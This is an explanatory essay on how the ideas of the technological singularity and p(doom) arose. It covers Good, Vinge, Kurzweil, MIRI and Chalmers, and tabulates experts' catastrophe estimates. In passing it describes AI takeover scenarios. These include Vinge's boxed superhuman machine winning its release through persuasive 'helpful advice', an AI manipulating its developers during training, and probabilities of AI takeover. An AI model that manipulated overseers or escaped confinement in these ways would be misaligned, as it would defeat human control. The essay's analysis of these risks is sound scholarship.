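# The singularity and p(doom): how two framings of AI risk arose, what they mean and what they do to the people who use them

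## How the idea of a technological singularity arose

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes technological change too fast or too strange for humans to predict or control. P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's estimate of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe for humanity. People who argue about the long-run future of AI use both terms, often in the same conversation.

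Three other terms are common in writing on the subject. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. A superintelligence is an AI far better than any human at almost all intellectual work. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, even if people survive. Much of the dispute is about how likely AGI is to lead to superintelligence, and how likely superintelligence is to cause a catastrophe.

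The singularity is the older of the two expressions. It began in the 1950s as a remark about the pace of change. Over the next four decades, writers expanded the idea to include superhuman machines, a predicted date for the singularity and the possibility of extinction.

### A word from mathematics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, often because its value grows without limit nearby. The usual example is 1/x, which grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero and is undefined at zero.

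Whether a growing quantity reaches a singularity depends on how fast its growth rate rises with its size. Suppose a quantity x grows in proportion to its size, so that dx/dt = kx. The solution is exponential growth, x = x₀eᵏᵗ, which doubles at fixed intervals but is finite on every date, so it never reaches a singularity. Now suppose that x grows in proportion to its square, so that dx/dt = kx². The solution is x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t), and the denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(kx₀). Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Heinz von Foerster's 1960 "doomsday equation" for world population has roughly this form. Since no physical quantity becomes infinite, such a model must fail before the date of its singularity.

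The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word "singularity" to human history in an obituary of John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing and game theory. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes in how people live. These gave "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", a point past which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

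That one sentence, Ulam's summary, is the whole record. It doesn't mention thinking machines, and it comes directly after a worry of von Neumann's that humanity might lose its interest in abstract science. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term in mathematics. Near such a point, a function of complex numbers comes as close as you like to every possible value, so it has no trend to extrapolate. Both men knew this, but nothing in the obituary suggests that either meant the term in that sense.

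Ulam also recorded that von Neumann had forecast the events leading to the Second World War remarkably well. After the war, von Neumann wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate. Ulam wondered whether an overly formal, game-theoretic way of thinking had led him to treat history as more rational than it is.

### Machines that design machines

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, traces the idea of a superhuman machine to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1959, the British statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism by which this could happen, and in 1965 he gave it its lasting form.

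Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued as follows:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
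5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's argument is nearly true by definition up to the explosion, because a machine that is better than every engineer at everything is also better at engineering. The explosion does not follow from the definition, since progress could still stall if each improvement were smaller or harder to find than the last. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow but gave no argument for this. He expected machines to surpass human ability because he thought a machine of ordinary human ability would probably become ultraintelligent at double the cost.

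He also considered an objection from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that such a machine could gradually improve itself instead.

Later writers have sometimes left out Good's proviso that the machine be docile enough to help people control it. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, ends its quotation at "the last invention that man need ever make". Without the proviso, the sentence reads as a promise, but Good made all the machine's benefits depend on that docility and did not say how to ensure it.

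I. J. Good's 1965 monograph opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He suggested valuing such a machine at a "megakeynes", a million times the economist J. M. Keynes's worth to the world, which someone had put at £100 billion or more. But he noted that "the sign is uncertain", meaning the value could be negative, because the machine might make the human race redundant.

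Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did. Some of his engineering guesses have lasted better than the date. He expected a very large artificial neural network that would learn by positive and negative reinforcement and handle ordinary language with great facility. (He also expected the artificial neurons to talk to one another by miniature radio.)

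Good's forecast put personal odds on an unprecedented event long before the term p(doom) existed. He belonged to a minority of statisticians who held that a probability can be subjective, meaning a number for how strongly someone believes something, rather than a measured frequency. The same monograph, the founding text of the intelligence explosion, defends that view at some length and describes reasoning as logic plus probability.

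### The limit on prediction

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, applied the word "singularity", which Good had not used, to the creation of machines more intelligent than humans. He did so first in a magazine column in 1983 and then in the novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986). The idea spread through an essay he wrote for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993.

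In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted both of his predecessors. He wrote that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence "the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he thought, the world would get more technical riches than it could absorb.

He saw four ways to get there:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
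- large computer networks that wake up, together with their users, as a superhuman entity
- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhuman
- biological improvement of the human intellect

All but the biological route depend largely on computer hardware, and Vinge expected success within thirty years mainly because hardware was steadily improving. His friend Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been predicting success within thirty years for three decades. Vinge therefore gave calendar dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is now four years away.

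Vinge's most original contribution was the idea that people cannot predict what will happen after the singularity. He began with evolution. Animals can adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests changes in the world itself. Humans can simulate the results in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that minds able to run such simulations much faster still would be as different from us as we are from the lower animals, and that every existing model of the future would then be useless. In his account, writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to extrapolate carefully, were the first to encounter this limit, as "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set their unknowable worlds millions of years ahead, but now those worlds seemed only decades away.

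Vinge admitted that he had only analogies to go on for what happens after the singularity. He then spent several pages describing that period, with minds that copy and merge parts of themselves and communicate at bandwidths far beyond speech. If those pages are worth reading, then the singularity makes the future harder to predict but not completely unpredictable.

He was firmest that no one could prevent the singularity if it was possible. Even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it, he wrote, work would continue. Each advance in automation brings such economic, military and even artistic advantage, he argued, that banning it only ensures that someone else achieves it first.

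Vinge also thought safeguards would fail. He argued that a superhuman machine could escape even if engineers confined it and only asked it questions. He compared it to a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, it could surely work out some "helpful advice" that would lead to its release. Engineers could also build rules into the machine's mind, but he thought rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able, and competition would favour the more dangerous models.

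This is a claim about politics, and Vinge gave it little support. The essay's only example of a ban comes from a novel, Frank Herbert's *Dune*, and he did not look at cases in which states have agreed to hold back a weapon or a line of research. He also allowed that the singularity might not happen. Machines might be unable to think, as the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose had argued. Or single neurons might compute far more than most people assumed, in which case the hardware of 1993 might be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Progress in hardware would then level off in the early 2000s, because no one could automate the design work needed to keep it going, and there would be no runaway. Although he had called the event inevitable, Vinge insisted that people could still set its "initial conditions", as small things set off an avalanche.

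Vinge's essay describes both dangers and benefits, so later pessimists and enthusiasts could each reasonably trace their views to it. He thought the era after humans could be "pretty bad". The physical extinction of the human race was one possibility, and perhaps not the most frightening. He also pictured minds of roughly human ability serving as components of larger ones, with a single-minded dedication that people today would treat as madness. The best case was a golden age with something like immortality. He had hoped to show that amplifying human intelligence would be safer than building AI, but found that he could not. One of his readers had warned that it might create "a rather sinister elite", and humans have an evolved tendency toward deadly competition that a newly built mind might lack. He concluded that the new era was too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil".

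### Dates from a curve

Much of the enthusiasm came through the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who thought the singularity could be plotted on a graph. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) began by describing a common mistake. People expect the present rate of change to continue because they judge the future by the recent past, and any short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. Kurzweil argued that the rate itself rises.

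Biological and technological evolution both speed up because they use the methods produced at one stage to create the next. As a process becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, which increases the acceleration. Each technology eventually reaches its limits, but another replaces it and the overall curve continues. In computing, Kurzweil counted five such technologies over the twentieth century: mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, applies only to integrated circuits. Kurzweil plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 machines and found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year after that.

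Kurzweil concluded from this that if the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. A steady doubling gives about 15,000, and his higher figure presumably reflects his view that the doubling is itself getting faster. The arithmetic is sound enough, but a "year of progress" is a problematic unit. Unlike calculations per second per dollar, which can be measured, it depends on which inventions one counts as major and how one spaces them.

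Kurzweil acknowledged that his singularity is not one in the mathematical sense. Growth rates stay finite, "albeit extraordinarily large", and the break appears only from the limited viewpoint of present-day humans. He also differed from Vinge on prediction. He said that he had once found it hard to see past the arrival of superhuman machines, but that after twenty years of thinking about it he could say meaningful things about what follows. He expected people to merge with their technology, so that civilization would remain human, and he expected superhuman intelligences to look to unenhanced humans like "transcendent servants". But he also wrote that progress would "literally get out of our control".

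In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that both hardware and software would reach the human level by 2029, according to a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts. He also bet that by then a computer would pass the Turing test by holding a written conversation well enough to be taken for a person. He put the singularity itself at 2045 because, as he explained in his questions and answers on the book, the nonbiological intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing.

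Kurzweil has since kept to both dates, 2029 and 2045. Galeon and Reedy (2017), in *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, quoted him repeating them, and he kept them in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Such consistency is unusual among forecasters, and it makes his 2029 prediction easy to check. The 2045 prediction is harder to test because it relies on a threshold picked from a smooth curve, which is partly a matter of taste. AI Impacts asks why a profound disruption should wait for a billionfold increase, when the changes Kurzweil expected in the early 2030s would seem disruptive enough.

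### Three ideas under one name

By 2007 people were using "the singularity" for incompatible claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who had been writing about the subject since his teens, sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one (Yudkowsky 2007).

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide | Change follows smooth curves, so the arrival of new technologies, AI included, is predictable with fair precision | Kurzweil |
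| Event horizon | Minds smarter than humans will make the future different in kind from anything before | Predicting such a mind takes a mind as smart, so the future beyond it is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop | The loop runs away and reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

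Although the core claims support one another, the strong claims tend to conflict. Extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099 contradicts the strong event-horizon view, which holds that nobody can predict what such minds will do. It also contradicts the strong explosion view, because once machines are the designers, progress should run at the speed of transistors and outpace the old trend. Kurzweil, for example, predicts that machines will reach the human level in 2029 and that the singularity will follow sixteen years later, as the same trend continues. The strong form of Good's argument implies a much shorter gap.

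Yudkowsky also stated the condition for an explosion, which Good had left out. He compared it to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement in intelligence must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement triggers 0.9 others, the chain produces ten improvements in total and then dies out. If the figure stays above one, the chain keeps growing until some physical limit stops it. The intelligence explosion is therefore a hypothesis about the size of this figure, and people who accept the logic can still disagree about the figure.

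He was less reliable on the history. He called the event horizon the original meaning of the word and credited Vinge with coining it, though Vinge himself had quoted Ulam's earlier use of it in a sentence about von Neumann. Vinge's essay also doesn't belong wholly to one school. It bases its dates on a hardware trend and describes the event as a runaway like Good's, so only the opaque wall is distinctively Vinge's.

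People still use "singularity" in different senses. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, announced that "we are now in the singularity", and described the transition as one exponential curve with no single tipping point. He was describing accelerating change, so anyone who thought he was reporting an intelligence explosion would have misunderstood him. Vinge would probably have used a different word for what Altman described, because he considered an intellectual runaway essential to a singularity.

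### The institute that changed its name

Yudkowsky had a practical stake in these distinctions because he had helped found an organization to bring about a singularity. *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) defined the singularity as the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence. He planned to do this with a "seed AI", a program that would improve itself until it could decide what to do next. In July 2000, he and two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, set up the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It won tax-exempt status in April 2001, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky wrote that its long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity".

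The founders wanted to create a greater-than-human intelligence as soon as possible because they assumed it would necessarily have greater-than-human morality. MIRI, as the institute is now called, explained this in a strategy statement of January 2024. Yudkowsky came to think the assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what people now call alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue goals that are good for humans.

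The institute's early papers make the change look less abrupt. It first told the tax authorities that its mission was to create a "Friendly" self-improving AI, and in June 2001 it published a long document on how to design one. So the founders were already working on benevolent goals while they still hoped to speed up the AI's arrival. Over those years, they seem to have stopped believing that an AI would become benevolent largely on its own.

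As its worries grew, the Singularity Institute moved away from Kurzweil's version of the idea. In an introduction to its work, it wrote that it did not know when the intelligence explosion would occur. It suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that needed new insight and would not "fall to Moore's Law". It thought the danger came from machines that were indifferent to people and needed the same scarce resources, and it regarded robot rebellions as science fiction. But its yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, covered brain-computer interfaces, robotics and regenerative medicine as well as AI, which kept the broad sense of "singularity" in use.

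The arrangement ended when the Summit was sold to Singularity University, a private teaching institute that Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had announced in 2009. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* reported the sale and said that the Singularity Institute would change its name as part of the deal and planned to spend much more of its money on research. The following month it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MIRI (2013) said it changed its name because people confused the two organizations with "Singularity" in their names. It chose a bland replacement because researchers had said they could feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and it cited the Santa Fe Institute and the Stanford AI Laboratory as models.

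The institute changed its name but kept its mission word for word: to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society. The announcement does not suggest that it had lost faith in the singularity. In effect, the institute kept Good's argument while the singularity brand went to the people who talked about exponential technologies.

MIRI has since become far more pessimistic about where that argument leads. It now says it expects human extinction by default if companies build superintelligence before anyone solves alignment, and it wants all AI development to stop until someone does.

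## What p(doom) means and where the term came from

P(doom) is a number for how strongly someone believes AI will lead to catastrophe. MIRI conveys that strength in words when it writes that it expects human extinction by default.

### A number for a belief

A p(doom) is a subjective probability of the kind that Good defended, a degree of belief written as a number from 0 to 1 (or 0% to 100%). Other probabilities come from counting. If three in every thousand houses of a certain type burn down each year, an insurer can use that frequency to set its prices. Nobody can count AI catastrophes in this way, because none has happened. *What is "p(doom)"?*, an introduction for newcomers, explains that a p(doom) of 20% doesn't mean that doom has occurred in 20% of similar cases. A person who gives doom 20% thinks it exactly as likely as drawing a red ball from a bag of 100 balls, 20 of them red. Two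 people can look at the same evidence and choose different numbers without either making an arithmetic mistake, but each person's own numbers have to fit together, so someone who gives doom 20% must give its absence 80%. If someone makes many predictions, others can also check their calibration, which is good if the things they give 10% happen about one time in ten.

Mathematicians write P(A) for the probability of an event A, and a vertical bar for "given that". P(doom | AGI) is therefore the probability of doom given that someone builds AGI. If AI can cause doom only once AGI exists, then

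P(doom) = P(AGI) × P(doom | AGI).

Two people can both have a p(doom) of 20% if one thinks AGI is 40% likely this century and doom 50% likely if it comes, while the other is sure that AGI is coming but fairly hopeful about the result. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum therefore proposed that people state the two probabilities separately.

The word "doom" also suggests a fated outcome, but p(doom) is only meant to be the chance of a catastrophe. Someone with a high p(doom) can still think that people could prevent one.

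### From a sceptic's comment to a newspaper headline

The earliest known use of the term is in a comment that a programmer called Tim Tyler posted on LessWrong on 25 May 2009. LessWrong is the main forum of the rationalist community, a network of people who try to reason with explicit probabilities and who have long discussed AI risk. Tyler wondered why "p(doom) has apparently been so consistently overestimated", and his explanation was that "doom sells". He was writing about the end of the world in general, and his examples were the Doomsday Clock, which had stood at about five minutes to midnight for over fifty years, and Martin Rees, who had got people's attention by putting the probability at 0.5 in his book *Our Final Century*.

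In 2010 he was equally suspicious of organisations that raised money to prevent doom. He wrote that anyone interested in p(DOOM) might do better not to consult "a DOOM-mongering organisation" that wanted their dollars to help it save the world. In another comment he named the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI. He argued that people with extreme views about a risk are the most likely to found such organisations, and that they then attract others who share those views. Their warnings would therefore be loud whatever the true value of p(DOOM), and he wanted someone to study this effect so that people could see what remained of the warnings after allowing for it. Vladimir Nesov, another member of the forum, thought Tyler's comparisons with doomsday cults were obvious and obviously irrelevant.

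The first person known to have written "p(doom)" was a critic of people who warn of doom. Critics now often treat the term as the in-group jargon of "doomers", a usually hostile label for people who think an AI catastrophe is likely.

A LessWrong reader who searched for uses of the term after 2010 found none until 6 November 2021, when the alignment researcher Rohin Shah used it in an online chat with Yudkowsky. MIRI published the log the following March as Shah and Yudkowsky (2022), *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*. Yudkowsky had been describing an AI that starts to manipulate people while its developers are still training it. Shah could see this leading to an existential catastrophe if the developers weren't worried by such an early warning sign, and called that point "potentially cruxy for p(doom)". (In the community's slang, a crux is a point on which changing your mind would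 change your conclusion.) By this time "doom" meant a catastrophe from AI.

Shah didn't explain the expression and Yudkowsky didn't ask about it, perhaps because people were already using it in private. But both men belonged to a circle that writes P(something) for anything uncertain, so Shah could equally have made it up on the spot and expected Yudkowsky to understand. Nobody has documented a link between Shah's use and Tyler's.

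Some people have credited Yudkowsky with the term. In the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, the writer recalls assuming that he had more or less coined it and being surprised to learn that he dislikes it. The post also records an exchange about "Death with Dignity", an April 2022 essay in which Yudkowsky discussed humanity's chances of survival in log-odds. Log-odds are the logarithm of an event's odds, which are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. On this scale, going from 0.1% to 0.2% is about as large a step as going from 33% to 50%. Orthonormal, a LessWrong member, argued that p(doom) was "a predictable outgrowth" of the discussion the essay started. Yudkowsky answered that the essay was about fighting for changes in log-odds and that he never tried to give an absolute number in it. The term can't have begun with the essay, because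 Shah's message came five months earlier. A reasonable guess is that the essay made people more willing to share their numbers.

The term's later spread is much better documented. On 13 March 2023, the day before OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, the blogger Scott Alexander listed estimates of the risk ranging from 2% to more than 90% in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023). That spring and summer Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent researchers, began to warn the public about AI, and reporters picked up the shorthand that people around them were using. In July, Australia's ABC News introduced it as a term that had "started as a dark in-joke". On 6 December the *New York Times* published Kevin Roose's article "Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric". The following year the Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard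 Wizard launched a record label, p(doom) Records.

### What a bare number leaves out

Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, wrote that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. LessWrong members had noticed this ambiguity well before the term became popular. *Disambiguating Doom*, an older post there, distinguished "gigadeath", in which billions of people die, from human extinction and from an existential disaster, in which the future loses a significant part of its potential value. These outcomes don't always occur together. For example, a plague might kill billions but leave survivors who rebuild everything, or machines might take permanent control without killing anyone.

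Existential catastrophe is a hard concept to apply. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition includes any permanent and drastic loss of potential. If people lived well for millions of years but could never expand beyond the solar system, that could qualify, though few people would call it doom.

Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists many of the questions that people can have in mind when they give a p(doom), and a reader replied with a dialogue that shows how this can lead to misunderstanding. Alice and Bob both think that AI will very probably take power away from humans, and neither is much worried that it will kill everyone. Alice counts the loss of power as doom and gives 90%. Bob counts only extinction, gives 5% and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice wrongly concludes that Bob thinks a loss of power is unlikely. He thinks it is 95% likely and accepts it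 for the sake of progress. Their forecasts are nearly the same, but they disagree about whether it matters if humans stay in charge.

A deadline can change the figure just as much. King's list includes the chance that AI kills us within five to ten years and the chance that it does so within 80 to 200, and he notes that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means at any time in the future. The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* defines the term by what happens "in the coming decades". As an illustration, if someone believes the risk is a constant 1% a year, their chance of catastrophe is about 10% over ten years and 63% over a century, and it approaches 100% with no deadline. Few speakers are as specific as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who in September 2026 put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%.

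Many estimates are also conditional. In October 2026, Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute, put the chance of doom at 50% if someone creates superintelligence. His overall figure for doom from superintelligence must be lower unless he is certain that someone will create it.

One widely read list puts Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, at "10–90%". In the 2022 post behind that entry, he discussed what would happen if developers built very powerful AI soon. He wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in that case below 10% or above 90%. He was describing the range of opinions he found reasonable under that assumption, but the list presents it as his own forecast.

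An estimate of p(doom) can also be conditional on what people do about the danger. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* recommends separating the chance of doom if developers build superintelligence soon, using present techniques, from the overall chance. Two people can agree on how hard superintelligence is to handle but disagree on how competently humanity will handle it, or the reverse. A commenter there objected that developers will have moved on to other techniques by the time anyone builds superintelligence, so the conditional figure could greatly overstate the risk.

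Finally, estimates differ in whether they take other people's views into account. Hinton gave both kinds in a June 2024 question-and-answer session with the AI evaluator METR. His independent impression was above 50%, but his all-things-considered estimate was 10–20% because many people whose judgement he respected were less worried. It is sensible to treat informed disagreement as evidence that you may be wrong, but how alarmed Hinton seems depends heavily on which number a listener hears.

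Ordinary self-doubt can move an estimate even further. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* gives a later estimate by a writer who had previously assigned probabilities to eleven reasons for optimism and combined them into an "inside view" of about 37.5%. This seemed far too high to the writer, who reduced it to 3.38% to allow for possible biases and factors the model missed. That cut the odds by a factor of about seventeen.

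### One forecaster, three answers

Paul Christiano led the language-model alignment team at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. In April 2023, after seeing people misinterpret some numbers he had given on a podcast, he published a post that answered several versions of the question at once. He gave three main figures:

- 22% for an AI takeover
- 20% for the death of most humans within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete
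- 46% for humanity having "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within the same ten years

These estimates overlap. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces the smaller estimates he used to build them, and those smaller estimates can be rearranged into four mutually exclusive outcomes.

| Outcome | Counts towards takeover | Counts towards most humans dying | Counts towards an irreversibly damaged future |
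| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI takes over and most people die | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| AI takes over and most people survive | 11% | – | 11% |
| Most people die without a takeover, for example in a more destructive war | – | 9% | 9% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way | – | – | 15% |
| Total | 22% | 20% | 46% |

Christiano's totals of 22% for takeover and 20% for mass death share only 11 percentage points. Most people survive in half of his takeovers, and nearly half of the mass deaths involve no takeover. This split is approximate because the ten-year limit applied to the deaths and not explicitly to the takeovers. When a reader pointed this out, Christiano replied that he expected almost all the takeover risk to fall within those ten years anyway. About a third of the 46% involves neither a takeover nor mass death.

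Christiano also divided the risk of takeover by who builds the AI responsible. He gave a 15% chance to takeover by systems that humans build, and 7% to the case where those systems behave but build smarter ones that don't. When asked for the probability if nobody tried to prevent a takeover, he raised the 15% to about 50%. He warned that "no effort" was hard to define, because companies would want their products to work and it was unclear which precautions to exclude.

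He said the percentages were so rough that readers should treat them as having half a significant figure, and that he might give 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Only the 15% had much to do with his job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that.

News coverage left out these distinctions. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* reported the podcast interview under a headline giving a 50% chance, and called Christiano one of ChatGPT's creators. On 3 May, less than a week after Christiano's post, Bove (2023) wrote in *Fortune* that Christiano had warned of AI taking control of humanity and annihilating it. A reader of both would probably conclude that he thought extinction as likely as not, but he had put the chance of most humans dying, from any cause connected with AI, at 20%. Scott Alexander's list had put him at 10–20% in March, so anyone comparing the published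 numbers would also have thought that his estimate had more than doubled in seven weeks.

### What some well-known people have said

The estimates below run from almost impossible to almost certain, and no two rows ask quite the same question.

| Person | Estimate | Date | What it refers to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher, then at Meta | below 0.01% | April 2024 | AI wiping out humanity, which he thought less likely than an asteroid doing so |
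| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | 5–50% | May 2011 | an answer to questions about risks from AI |
| Scott Aaronson, computer scientist | 5–50% | October 2026 | humans dooming themselves, with AI as one cause; the range depends on the definition |
| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum | 12% | August 2025 | doom at any time; at least 9% for extinction by 2050 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | 10–20% | August 2026 | AI wiping out humanity, as a "gut feeling" |
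| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | about 20% | July 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | September 2025 | things going "really, really badly" |
| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | 46% | April 2023 | an irreversibly damaged future within ten years of powerful AI |
| Geoffrey Irving, computer scientist | 50% | October 2026 | doom if someone creates superintelligence |
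| Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety | above 80% | December 2023 | doom, with no outcome or deadline attached |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.9% or more | undated | doom within a hundred years |

Christiano, Legg and Irving put their figures in writing. Bengio, Amodei, Buterin, Aaronson and Hinton gave theirs in interviews or conversations. LeCun's percentage comes from a news report, but he has since made the same kind of comparison himself. Scribner quotes him as saying that p(doom) is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" and that any guess is a wild one.

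Several of these numbers are old. The 2023 estimates date from GPT-4's first year, and Bengio, Christiano and Hendrycks might answer differently now. Legg's estimate is the oldest by far. He gave it on LessWrong in May 2011, though at least one popular list dates it to May 2025, which is when an editor looked up the page.

Some people have changed their estimates a lot. Hendrycks went from about 20% to 80% in two years. Aaronson's estimate was 2% on Alexander's list in March 2023, and the bottom of his present range is more than double that, although he may also be using a broader definition of doom. But Hinton's published range in August 2026 was the same as his all-things-considered figure in June 2024. He told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess".

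## The view that a singularity is a sound forecast

A high p(doom) often depends on expecting AI to pass quickly from human ability to far beyond it. Good wrote that this would "unquestionably" happen but did not elaborate. The philosopher David Chalmers developed the remark into a full argument after an invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit prompted him to think about it.

### From human level to superintelligence

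Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished three levels of ability. "AI", in his usage, is a machine at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than any person. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued as follows:

1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. Soon after there is AI, there will be AI+.
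3. Soon after there is AI+, there will be AI++.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his claim is much weaker than the dated predictions of Vinge and Kurzweil. He wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within thirty years would surprise him, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

Every step also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using an ability they have to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers did not count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion trivial. If clever machines turn out to be unable to design cleverer ones, that inability does not count as a defeater, and the argument fails.

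For the first premise, he argued that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it. Evolution also produced human intelligence without any foresight, and engineers have foresight. The second premise relies on the fact that people can usually improve a program or a training method once they have it. (Brain simulation is an exception, because a more faithful copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original.)

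The third premise comes from Good. Chalmers supported it with what he called a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the system that started the process. But there would be no explosion if a 10% gain led to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, because intelligence would level off about 21% above where it began.

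Chalmers thought diminishing returns of this kind were perhaps the most serious potential flaw in the argument. He replied that small differences in ability seem to produce large differences in results. He gave the example of Alan Turing, who designed a computer when an average person would have designed nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objected that this example comes from the very beginning of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make, and that a single early case can't show that returns stay high over dozens of generations. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was and much worse at designing computers. These objections to the example seem right to me, but they leave the thesis unsupported rather than refuted.

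Some people doubt that intelligence is a single, measurable thing, so Chalmers restated the argument without that concept. His version assumes only that some ability amplifies itself and is linked to other abilities people care about. An ability amplifies itself if having more of it makes a system proportionately better at building systems that have it. His example was programming. A machine that programs better than people could write a program that is better still at programming, and this skill might bring other kinds of reasoning with it. It might not bring wisdom or happiness, and he left open how much it would bring.

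Chalmers thought that if anything stopped an intelligence explosion, it would most likely be that people did not want to build such machines or prevented one another from doing so. When he raised this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States would not hold back, because a foreign power might then build them first. Vinge had made the same prediction about every government.

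### Growth that reaches infinity

How fast an explosion would go depends on how strongly growth feeds on itself. One equation covers most of the possibilities:

dN/dt = aN¹⁺ᵏ

N is the quantity that grows, a sets the overall speed and k is the strength of the feedback. If k is zero, growth is exponential and never reaches infinity.

If k is greater than zero, N reaches infinity after a time of 1/(akN₀ᵏ), where N₀ is its starting value. Each doubling takes 2⁻ᵏ times as long as the last. When k is 1, all the doublings together take only twice as long as the first. Even with weak feedback, N reaches infinity in a finite time. When k is 0.1, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the last, and all the doublings together take about fifteen times as long as the first. Strictly, only k = 1 gives a hyperbola, but writers commonly call the whole family hyperbolic growth.

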